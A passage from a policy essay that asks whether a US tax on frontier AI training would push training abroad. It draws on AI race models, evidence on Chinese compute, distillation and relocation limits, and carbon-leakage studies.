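If a bigger tax takes 0.8 off the leader's capability, the foreign team wins by 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the tax takes off 1.2, the foreign team wins by 0.6 and the chance falls back to 40 percent. The worst tax in this model is the one that makes the two teams equal. A foreign winner is as safe as a domestic winner with the same lead, because Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same attitude to risk. Their model supports the fear that close races make developers careless, but not the separate claim that foreign developers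 are less careful to begin with.

### When compute becomes more expensive

A tax on training acts through costs, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put them at the centre. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

Performance: p = B × X_p^β

Safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

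X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute spent on performance and safety. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and A and B set how productive the developer is. The exponent θ describes how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Its safety, s, is the odds that it avoids a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one.

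If all developers are identical and pay the same price, a higher price makes the world safer only when θ is greater than α ÷ β. For example, suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a price rise leads developers to halve their spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding disaster improve by about 19 percent, because the drop in performance makes safety much easier. If θ is 0.5, the odds get worse by about 16 percent, because the loss of safety work matters more. A worldwide compute tax that didn't exempt the compute used for safety could therefore raise risk even without leakage.

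Jensen and colleagues also hold one developer's compute price fixed and vary the other's, which is closer to a one-country tax. When the second developer's compute is almost free, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100 percent, because nobody can compete with that developer and it can spend heavily on safety. As its price rises, competition returns and safety falls. If θ isn't too low, safety improves again as the price rises further.

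In this model, a one-country tax does harm if it takes away an overwhelming advantage, but it may help if the developers are closer together. Such a tax is like a price rise for everyone followed by a discount for the foreign developer. When safety gets much harder with capability, the price rise reduces risk and a modest discount adds some back. The discount adds more risk if it goes to a developer that is behind. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's short summary of the research, notes that a small lead can be especially bad for safety, since the developer behind may give up safety to catch up.

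The model also applies to slowing careful developers while careless ones carry on. It supports the common-sense policy of helping the careful developer when the other believes that safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. But if the developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often safer to give cheap compute to the one that worries less. That developer gives up safety most readily under pressure, so a cost advantage makes it more careful, while the more worried developer gives up little safety even when it is behind. A tax on a careful country might therefore do less harm than Anthropic's reasoning suggests. This holds only for some parameter values, and the results concern discounts, which are not the exact opposite of a tax.

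Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, and they don't claim to have proved them in general. Developers in the model also can't enter or leave the race, so the model can't represent a tax that makes one company give up frontier training or leads a new company abroad to start it.

### When regulating a race helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when an AI race needs regulation. Developers in their model either follow safety precautions or ignore them. Ignoring them multiplies a developer's speed by a factor s but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has gained. Developers copy whichever strategy is doing better, so ignoring precautions can spread even when everyone would be better off following them.

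If the race is short and the final prize is large, whether regulation helps depends on the chance of a setback and on s, the speed of reckless developers relative to careful ones. Developers as a group are better off if they are all careful when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, but carefulness spreads without regulation only when that chance is above 1 − 1/(3s). If reckless developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent, and regulation helps when the chance is between them. Above 78 percent developers are careful anyway, and below 33 percent the progress lost to regulation outweighs the setbacks it prevents.

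The lower threshold is probably too high for catastrophic risk. Han and colleagues count losses to the developers, who share the damage in an extended version, but leave out losses to everyone else. Counting those losses would justify regulation at much lower probabilities.

Their regulation also applies to every developer, so we have to adapt the example to a rule in one country. Suppose the setback is a global catastrophe, and each of two reckless developers has a 60 percent chance of causing it. One country then forces its developer to be careful. The foreign developer will now win, since it needs only two-thirds as much time. If either developer could have caused the catastrophe, the total chance falls from 84 percent to 60. If only the winner's conduct matters, the chance stays at 60. The rule doesn't raise the risk in either case, because the foreign developer was already ignoring safety.

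The model also includes developers that start out careful and then copy what their rival did last. If the foreign rival is one of these, a binding rule at home would keep both sides careful. A tax on the quantity of training wouldn't have this effect, since it doesn't require anyone to take precautions. Later work by Han and others found that taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but that only the taxes can go too far and hold back useful innovation. Jensen and colleagues, who summarise this work, note that it leaves out international competition.

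### From the models to a tax

In all three models, rivals can win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution, so a tax that leaves it far enough ahead changes nothing. The size of the tax therefore has to be compared with the size of the lead. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the US lead is about six or seven months, and Chinese developers rely on US progress for much of their own.

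The leader's closest rival may be in the same country. Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI at its own game, and a US tax would slow both. If it slowed them equally, the gap would stay the same, and so would the pressure on the leader to cut corners. A foreign developer would start to affect how careful the leader is only once the tax had brought that developer close to second place. In the models, fewer teams usually means a safer race, so a tax could also reduce risk by leading some domestic developers to merge or drop out.

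A developer will also give up more safety the more it stands to lose by coming second. If several companies can share the market, a shrinking lead is less of a threat. Customers may even reward safety, in which case competition gives developers a reason to take care. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe.

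None of the models includes the benefit of delay described in the previous section, either. This is because developers in the first two make their choices only once, and in the third, the chance of a setback doesn't fall as the world learns more about safety.

The change in Anthropic's policy is some evidence that competition makes companies less careful, because Anthropic gave up a safety commitment and cited its competitors' behaviour as a reason. But it had other reasons too, those competitors included US companies, and by Karpf's account Anthropic was in the lead seven months later. We can't tell from this one case how much less careful a company would be if a foreign rival were two months behind it instead of six.

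### Whether any lead is large enough

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are in a race, but he thinks giving up safety rules would not help them win it. He argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last, citing a performance gap between US and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He also argues that good regulation often helps innovation, and that racing without safeguards would leave every country exposed to the same dangers.

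The evidence that leads are short supports both sides. If any lead will soon disappear, a country loses little by giving up part of it for safety. But the race models predict the least care when a lead is small and fragile, and a modest tax could then let a rival overtake. Abiri's point about innovation doesn't apply well to a tax, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules that pushed companies to find better methods, whereas a tax on frontier training is meant to reduce that training.

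His third point is the most useful here. A country that relaxes its rules to stay ahead makes its own training more dangerous, and any comparison between a tax and the alternative has to include that added danger. If the alternative is a race with relaxed rules, risk at home without the tax is higher than it looks today, so there is more risk for the tax to remove.

Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, wrote in December 2026 about Amodei's proposal to slow down by no more than the US lead over China. Several people in Washington had told her that the United States needed to be further ahead before it could slow down comfortably. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Judging by US policy, she concludes, the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better.

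Qian attributes this more to anxiety than to measurement. Chinese models had consistently trailed US ones in evaluations over the previous year, yet people kept describing China as catching up or about to win. They pointed to its electricity supply, engineers or data, but she argues that these advantages are often exaggerated or matter little for frontier models. Cheap electricity, for instance, does not replace the advanced chips Chinese developers lack. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

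Her criticism doesn't show that Amodei's ceiling is wrong. A tax that delayed US developers by longer than their lead could put someone else ahead. But unless someone specifies how many months of lead are enough, the ceiling rules out every tax in practice, including one that would delay them by only a few weeks.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* finds another difficulty in Amodei's essay, which calls for the United States to slow down while widening its lead, partly by restricting China's access to chips. The article tests this against a two-country model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. According to the article, a country that keeps racing while the leader pauses will stop once it sees a catastrophe as more harmful, but cutting its chip supply does not make it stop. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing AI incident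 data with Beijing.

The argument that a tax would backfire also assumes that China is determined to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* disputes this. It argues that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, and that a US effort to get there first could provoke a race. It recommends that the United States work on AI safety both on its own and with others. If the paper is right, a tax that made the United States look less like a competitor might lead Chinese developers to hurry less, and risk could fall abroad as well as at home.

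## The case that little training would move

A tax would push training out of the United States only if a US developer moved it abroad or a foreign rival found the chips, money and know-how to train more. People who expect little leakage think both would be difficult. They argue that US developers could not take their assets with them, and that the Chinese companies best placed to replace them rely so heavily on American progress that they would slow down too. Activity leakage would then be close to zero or even negative.

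### Whether developers could leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers a company that wants to escape the US government's power over it, perhaps because of strict rules on catastrophic risk. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights (the learned values that make up a finished model). If it kept renting computers from a US cloud provider, for example, the government could still enforce its rules through that provider.

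The president could block the move without Congress by using two laws, both of which can carry prison sentences. Under the Export Administration Regulations, taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it, and the president can change which items the controls cover. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and stop transactions that involve foreigners if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Almost any relocation involves dealings with foreigners, so the act would work even against a company that left its chips behind.

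The company could not leave unnoticed either, because a frontier developer would need millions of chips and smugglers often move only a few thousand at a time. It could abandon its US assets and start again, but Redwood Research thinks it would then lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. What the staff remembered would probably not make up for the lost weights and code. The big cloud companies have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The US government could press chip makers to refuse the company's new orders, because chip makers depend on US equipment and software. The company also could not use any bank that does business in the United States.

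This is a strong argument against a sudden departure, but a taxed company wants a lower bill rather than independence from the government. If the tax falls on the place of training, the company can put its next data centre in Canada or the Gulf and remain American in every other way. Redwood Research expects the government to resist gradual moves too, and cites a Biden-era rule that made companies keep at least half their compute in the United States. The government has since rescinded that rule, which would have allowed up to half of a company's compute to go abroad anyway. New foreign data centres could therefore produce substantial activity leakage over several years, though k should stay close to 1 because the same developer would be in charge. A tax on resident developers wherever they train would close this route, leaving only the full departure that Redwood Research considers difficult.

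The argument also depends on the president being willing to use these powers. A president who had supported the tax would have an obvious reason to use them, but one who disliked it might let companies avoid it. Redwood Research infers political will from the fact that both parties treat AI leadership as a matter of national security. President Trump's threat in November to tax US companies that build data centres abroad also suggests it. Although his administration has been fairly relaxed about selling chips to other countries, those sales earn money for US companies, unlike a developer's departure.

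China spent much of 2026 trying to keep its AI companies at home, with mixed results. Manus, a start-up from Wuhan, had moved its registration to Singapore in 2025, and Meta bought it for $2 billion. In April the Chinese authorities ordered the companies to undo the deal and temporarily barred Manus's founders from leaving China. The authorities also banned the export of frontier models and source code, and told AI companies to ask permission before raising Western money. Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* reports that founders kept moving to Singapore anyway, that they are now more discreet about it, and that some start their companies there.

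Most of these businesses have little to move. Some founders arrive with not much more than an idea, and contractors in Chengdu still do most of the engineering for one of the Singapore companies in the article. Some larger companies that wanted to list in China instead moved their holding companies to the mainland from places like the Cayman Islands. The article is good evidence that a government struggles to keep people from leaving, but much weaker evidence that a developer could get millions of chips past it.

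### What rivals would need in order to expand

If US developers trained less, a Chinese rival that wanted to fill the gap would first need chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that China's own production of AI chips will reach only 1 to 2 percent of US production in 2026. Most of the other chips China needs have to be American designs. According to IFP figures reported in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, remote access to data centres abroad supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, and smuggling supplies another fifth.

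The US government is now trying to close both channels. New rules make it much harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia's best chips in countries such as Malaysia, and Nvidia has begun to track where its chips are. The president of Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, has admitted that its model training will slow. But middlemen may be able to rent capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan, and the large Chinese companies are believed to hold big stockpiles of chips.

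A tax on US training would free some chips for other buyers. IFP notes in its work on exports that when chips are scarce, selling them to one customer leaves fewer for everyone else, and the reverse should hold when a large customer buys less. But the next buyer is likely to be American too. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Amazon does not expect to meet its customers' demand for computing this year or next. Those customers may only want to run finished models, which a training tax would not cover. If Chinese companies could rent chips freely in Southeast Asia, however, lower American demand would reduce rental prices there and those companies would train more. So the claim that few chips would move abroad depends on export controls, which have leaked badly before.

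Chinese developers are also short of money. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Investors who left a taxed US industry would find it hard to invest in Chinese developers instead, because Beijing now controls foreign funding.

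Customers could move more quickly. In May 2026, users of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, used the top American and Chinese developers' models about equally. A month later, use of the American models had risen by two-thirds, while use of the Chinese models had tripled to about 1.8 times the American level. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* attributes some of the shift to the US government's unpredictable decisions about who may use the best American models. A tax that made those models more expensive or led to fewer releases could have a similar effect.

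It's less clear that the customers would pay for much new training, and the evidence suggests that losing them would cause some leakage but not much. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so other cloud companies can sell access to them and undercut the developer. For one of its models, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), while the cheapest outside provider charged $0.18. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the best-known Chinese developers, have fallen 91 and 85 percent from their 2026 highs.

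Qian finds that engineers mostly move from China to the United States. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as US companies and have fewer chips for experiments. A tax would narrow those differences somewhat. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* describes the Trump administration pushing Chinese researchers out as a larger danger, and that could happen with or without a tax.

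### How far behind China would be on its own

In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk used the available figures to ask what would happen to Chinese AI if American AI slowed down. It starts from a finding by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the measured lead.

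IFP estimates that the top US developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese developers, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put the United States about 13 months ahead. The observed lag is shorter, which IFP attributes to distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. It estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about 6.5 months, half of the expected lead.

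These figures imply an exchange rate between compute and time. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute ratio is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months:

Lead from compute alone, in months = 3.25 × log₂(US compute ÷ Chinese compute)

On this scale, 6.5 months equals two doublings, which matches 80,000 Hours' comparison of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how a tax would change the lead. The table assumes that Chinese compute stays the same and that the lower US level lasts long enough for the gap to settle. The table is an illustration, since IFP did not make its estimate for this purpose.

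| US training compute, compared with no tax | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying recovers half of it | Lead if copying always recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 80 percent | 12 months | 6 months | 5.5 months |
| 50 percent | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 25 percent | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | 0 months |

Even a tax that halved US training would leave the United States three to five months ahead, which is within Amodei's limit. Lighter measures would barely change the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the main AI safety rules under discussion in late 2025 would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training. By the formula above, losing 2 percent of US compute would shorten the lead by about three days. The post itself gives compute more weight, equating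 a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years.

### Why a follower slows down with the leader

ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting" to "distillation" because copying outputs is only one way a follower benefits from being behind. In cycling, drafting means riding behind another cyclist, where there is less wind and keeping up takes less effort. An AI developer a few months behind can use methods that others have already paid to test. It can also buy specialised training data and practice tasks for less once they are no longer new, and it may learn from published research or stolen secrets.

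Knowing that something is possible also helps others reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

All of this copying depends on the leader producing a model first. If a tax delays the next American model by six months, a developer that planned to train on its outputs has to wait six months or manage without them. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but doesn't overtake it. A developer that relied only on its own research would continue at the same pace during the delay, and the American lead would shrink by the full six months.

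Leakage can then become negative. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* observes that new Chinese models tend to appear four to six months after the American models they resemble. Fewer American generations could therefore mean fewer Chinese ones. Suppose that in the base case foreign developers do 28 units of training instead of 30, while training in the taxing country falls by 20. Activity leakage is −10 percent, and risk leakage is −30 percent because each foreign unit carries three units of risk.

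It seems more likely to me that Chinese developers keep all their chips busy but end up with weaker models. Activity leakage is then zero. If the weaker models reduce risk intensity abroad by 5 percent, risk there falls from 90 to 85.5 units, and risk leakage is −22.5 percent. Followers might do more training of their own to make up for what they can no longer copy, though they would need spare chips for that.

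### A tax compared with a delay in release

ChinaTalk examines two kinds of slowdown. The one that resembles a tax restricts what developers use to build models, such as compute or AI systems that do AI research, and so slows progress at the frontier. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead under this kind of slowdown, but probably not all of it.

The second lets developers keep building but makes them test each new model for longer before releasing it. If copying is worth about six months to Chinese developers, a six-month delay takes away about six months of new models to learn from. Meanwhile, the American companies keep improving their in-house models, so the true gap stays about the same or widens.

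A tax on training belongs with the first kind. The finding that a slowdown would leave the lead intact doesn't support such a tax, because it comes from the release delay. A release delay also does little about the danger from models that a company uses internally. It may not reduce training at all, and without a fall in training at home, leakage can't be calculated. A government could tax training and also require longer tests before release. The tax would reduce training, and the tests would limit how much of the remaining progress followers could copy.

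### How much Chinese progress is copied

Distillation can work. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent by training it on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model. Chinese companies also copy at scale. Anthropic found that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. But neither figure measures how many months copying saves. IFP relied on scarce evidence, including those DeepSeek experiments. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gives a similar answer, that the gap could almost double without distillation.

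Other specialists think the effect is smaller. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) draws on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils. He says that developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a start, and that the big gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks whose answers a computer can check. Chinese developers could also pay experts at home to write the starting data, but they copy because it is much cheaper. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the impact of the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed as very mixed. If these writers are right, a slowdown by the leader would slow followers less than ChinaTalk expects.

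America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a constant lag of a few months fits a cycle of copying better than independent invention. But two countries whose compute grew at the same rate would also stay a constant distance apart, and the lag is not very constant, since Epoch AI gives a range of four to 14 months.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provides a more direct test. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would stop distilling other developers' models because copying would never let it truly surpass them. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. This is one company's account of itself, but it's what we would expect if ChinaTalk's argument is right.

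American developers have since made copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that Chinese models' lag, then three to six months, could grow to as much as nine. Restrictions on renting chips tightened at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much of any increase is due to having less data to copy.

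The crackdown gives the United States a longer lead, and so more room to slow down. But it also weakens one argument for a tax, because a Chinese developer that can no longer copy American models will not lose much when those models come later. Successful defences against distillation would therefore move leakage from negative towards zero, and the benefit of a tax would depend more on whether the chip controls held.

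### What happens when the gap closes

Once a follower catches up, it has nobody left to copy, and its speed depends on its own resources. So the last column of the table above can't be right for very heavy taxes, because it includes 6.5 months from copying even when the two countries are equal. On IFP's figures, the United States would still have four times as much compute as China after cutting its training by three-quarters, so a Chinese developer that caught up would not immediately overtake it.

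A tax that lasted many years would be more dangerous. Astral Codex Ten reports that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production, and the compute ratio would fall over that time. Developers that had followed ByteDance and learned to work without American models would be in the best position to take the lead.

The size of the current gap is also uncertain. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. According to NDTV, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, these figures measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. A government planning a tax would need to know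 how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier, which requires forecasting its chips, talent and methods.

All of these are also averages across many tasks, and they hide some of the abilities that matter most for catastrophic risk. According to ChinaTalk, China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software on its own. The same skill can help build the next generation of AI or break into computers. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking in agentic coding in mid-2026. Agentic coding is also one of the harder skills to protect from copying, because American companies can hide a model's reasoning but customers still see the code it writes and most of the steps it takes. A tax that kept the average lead at four months could still let a Chinese developer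 take the lead in coding.

### Taxing countries for which the argument fails

Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Followers elsewhere get much of what they copy from American developers, so they slow down when those developers do. A tax in a country with a small share of frontier training would not slow developers elsewhere. If France taxed its best-known AI developer, Mistral, then OpenAI and Alibaba would carry on as before, and Mistral's customers could choose from many other models.

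Small countries also have less power to stop a developer from leaving. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models as both American and British. If Britain taxed training on its territory, Google could train them on its computers in the United States, and the British government has far less power over chip makers and banks than the US government does. Activity leakage could approach 100 percent, but k would be close to 1 because Google would still be in charge.

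Countries that mainly rent out data centres are in an even weaker position. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives of training data. They planned to train a model on about 300 servers they had rented there, then fly home with it. If Malaysia had taxed the run, they could have taken the drives to another country with servers for rent.

China has a large AI industry and strong powers over it, but it doesn't lead the field. American developers adopt Chinese ideas for using chips more efficiently, so they might lose a little if China taxed its own training. But they would lose far less than Chinese developers would from a US tax, and they would have plenty of money to expand if Chinese competitors slowed down.

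## What carbon pricing and ship registration show about leakage

No country has taxed frontier training, so both sides have to guess how developers would respond, but carbon pricing and ship registration offer some evidence. Economists have estimated carbon leakage since the early 1990s, first with models and later with data from real carbon prices. Shipping has no comparable estimates, but it is closer to AI in one respect, because the danger a ship poses depends on how carefully its owner runs it, and owners can choose which country's rules apply.

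### How a model reaches 130 percent

*Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker, 2005) gives a much-cited leakage estimate of above 100 percent for the Kyoto Protocol, which limited emissions in industrialised countries but not in developing ones. Babiker used a computable general equilibrium model, which represents the world economy as regions and industries that trade with each other and finds the prices at which supply matches demand in all of them. Comparing runs with and without the limits shows how emissions change in each region.

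*Carbon leakage* (2007), part of a review by the IPCC, the UN climate panel, gives Babiker's range for leakage as 25 to 130 percent, depending on the assumptions. Ritz gives the range as 50 to 130 percent. Models of the same protocol with more conventional assumptions produce much lower figures. Paltsev put leakage at 10.5 percent, with an upper bound of 15 percent, and Kuik and Gerlagh put it at 11 percent, with an upper bound of 17 percent.

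Babiker reached his higher figures by changing three assumptions about energy-intensive goods such as steel. He assumed that a few large companies make them, each taking its rivals' behaviour into account. He also assumed that a company's average cost falls as it produces more, so when a mill loses orders to a foreign competitor, its cost per tonne rises while the competitor's falls, and it loses more orders. Finally, he assumed that steel from different countries is identical, so buyers switch for a small difference in price. Most models treat foreign and domestic steel as imperfect substitutes, which limits how much production can shift. Under Babiker's assumptions, a large part of an industry can move. If the foreign mills also burn more fuel per tonne, emissions abroad can rise by more than they fall at home.

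The IPCC considers such results unlikely. Energy-intensive industries that trade internationally account for only 15 to 20 percent of carbon dioxide emissions in industrialised countries. For leakage to be very high, most of the reduction would have to come from those industries moving abroad, and little from power stations, services and homes, which cannot easily move. Governments also tend to exempt or protect the industries most likely to leave. A review by Sijm and others, which the IPCC cites, adds that transport costs, local market conditions, differences between products and incomplete information favour local producers.

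These are good reasons to expect low leakage from climate policy as governments practise it. They are weaker evidence of what a mobile industry would do under a full tax, because an exemption keeps leakage low by leaving the industry mostly untaxed.

### Leakage in a single industry

A tax on frontier training would cover one activity, with no power stations or homes to bring the average down. Studies of single industries are therefore the closer comparison. Ritz's formula for such an industry has the same product of k and activity leakage that applies to AI, divided by a correction for regulated companies that become cleaner:

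Carbon leakage = k × output leakage ÷ [1 + g × (1/c − 1)]

Here k is the emissions intensity of the unregulated companies divided by that of the regulated companies before the policy starts. Output leakage is the share of lost production that reappears at unregulated companies. The regulated companies cut their output by the fraction c and their emissions per tonne by the fraction g. Leakage is proportional to k, so doubling k doubles leakage.

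The correction accounts for the gap between Ritz's two estimates for European steel, 75 percent and 25 to 30 percent. Suppose mills cut output by 10 percent and emissions per tonne by 20 percent. The divisor is then 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8, which lowers leakage from 75 percent to 27 percent. If emissions per tonne fell by only 5 percent, the divisor would be 1.45 and leakage would be 52 percent. Ritz therefore describes 25 to 30 percent as the low end and says leakage could be much higher.

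Ritz also explains why output leakage in an industry with few companies is often above 50 percent. In the simplest version, demand is a straight line and every company makes the same product. When regulated companies cut back, the price rises, and each unregulated company expands by as much as the whole market shrinks. Suppose the market shrinks by 10 tonnes. A single unregulated company adds 10 tonnes, so the regulated companies must have cut 20, and output leakage is 50 percent. Three unregulated companies add 30 tonnes, so the regulated companies must have cut 40, and output leakage is 75 percent. With N unregulated companies, output leakage is N ÷ (N + 1), however many regulated companies there are.

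| Unregulated companies | Output leakage | k at which carbon leakage reaches 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 2 |
| 2 | 67 percent | 1.5 |
| 3 | 75 percent | 1.33 |
| 5 | 83 percent | 1.2 |
| 10 | 91 percent | 1.1 |

The last column leaves out any gain in efficiency. In this model, output leakage can't exceed 100 percent, so a policy raises global emissions only if the unregulated companies emit more per unit of output than the regulated ones.

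Leakage is lower when products differ strongly and higher when companies compete on price. It can also be negative. Ritz gives the example of a single unregulated company with 40 percent of a market in which buyers respond little to price. That company earns more by cutting output and letting the price rise, so output leakage is −25 percent. But he regards this case as unusual, and leakage is no longer negative once there are three unregulated companies.

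### What researchers found after governments priced carbon

An emissions trading system caps total emissions and requires companies to hold a permit for each tonne they emit. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, compared forecasts of leakage from these systems with later evidence. They kept 64 studies from 1,767 search results, after excluding empirical studies with a substantial risk of bias.

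The forecasts come from 25 modelling studies. Their leakage rates range from −8 to 90 percent and average 27 percent. Estimates are nearly 5 percentage points lower for each additional 10 percent of world emissions that a system covers, and about 9 points lower when the policy includes a border charge or an output subsidy. General equilibrium models forecast leakage rates about 17 points lower than other models, many of which look at only one industry or energy source. That fits the idea that the overall leakage rate is lower when a model includes parts of the economy that can't easily move abroad.

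The studies of what happened afterwards measure different things, so Chen and colleagues pooled them in four groups.

| Where researchers looked for leakage | Studies pooled | Average effect | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Transfers of emissions within a company | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
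| Investment | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

These are effect sizes, not leakage rates, so the 0.03 isn't comparable to the 27 percent from the models. Where an interval includes zero, the data are consistent with no leakage, and only the investment result is clearly positive.

Studies covering only four years of China's pilot systems found investment leakage even though permits cost about $5 a tonne. Companies in those systems opened subsidiaries in unregulated parts of China and abroad. French and German companies under the EU system also invested more elsewhere, especially in industries that trade heavily or can move easily. Some of these studies count subsidiaries rather than emissions, so they show where companies are preparing to produce but not how much pollution follows. In AI, the corresponding sign would be new foreign data centres, which would appear before most of the training moved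 abroad.

Whether companies shifted emissions to their own unregulated operations varied by country. Regulated Chinese companies shifted emissions to unregulated sister companies, but a study of multinationals in the EU found no significant shift. Companies in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama cut emissions at their unregulated sites too, an effect called negative leakage. A country that taxed AI could hope for a similar effect if its developers applied better safety practices everywhere they trained.

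*Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses energy prices to study leakage because carbon prices have varied too little to show much. Taxes explain much of the difference in energy prices between countries, and a higher energy tax affects a factory much as a carbon price does. The paper compares 21 industries in 38 countries between 2005 and 2015. When energy prices in an industry rose by 1 percent, its domestic emissions fell by 0.52 percent and the carbon in its exports fell by 0.32 percent, while the carbon in imports barely changed.

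They turned these responses into a leakage rate for each country. They added the fall in exported carbon to the rise in imported carbon, assuming that foreign producers make up both, and divided the sum by the fall in domestic emissions. For the United States, a 1 percent rise in energy prices reduces exported carbon by 0.83 million tonnes, raises imported carbon by 0.16 million, and cuts domestic emissions by 14.5 million, so leakage is about 7 percent. The average across all countries is 25 percent, with China at 14 percent and Luxembourg at 44 percent.

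The country figures are not fully independent, because Misch and Wingender didn't have enough data to estimate each country's responses separately and applied the same ones to all of them. The United States has low leakage in their results because its traded goods account for little carbon compared with its total emissions. That is no evidence about American AI developers, who sell to customers all over the world.

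However, Li, Lu and Zhou (2024) report in *Production Leakage* that national carbon taxes led domestic companies to import more cement, iron and steel.

### Why forecasts and later studies differ

Part of the explanation is that the policies researchers could study were mild. Most of the trade research covers the early phases of the EU system, when governments gave vulnerable industries many free permits. Joltreau and Sommerfeld, whose review Chen and colleagues discuss, add that many companies could pass the cost on to customers and that energy was a small part of their costs.

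A mild policy also makes the leakage rate hard to measure. Misch and Wingender point out that if emissions at home hardly fell, a small change in trade is compatible with almost any leakage rate. The same would apply to a very small tax on frontier training. Observers might see no training move abroad and conclude that leakage was low, even though the tax had not reduced training at home either.

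The two kinds of research also cover different routes for leakage. A study of individual companies can't detect changes that spread through world markets. When many countries use less coal and oil, fuel becomes cheaper and other countries burn more of it. Kuik and Gerlagh found this to be the main source of leakage in their model. Misch and Wingender's method leaves it out, which could make their estimates too low. But many models assume that capital stays where it is, so they miss the investment leakage that Chen and colleagues found in the data.

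The evidence that leakage grows as carbon prices rise is weak. In the modelling studies, Chen and colleagues found that a higher carbon price went with very slightly lower leakage, possibly because it pushes companies towards cleaner production. They caution that the price and the leakage rate in such models often depend on the same assumptions.

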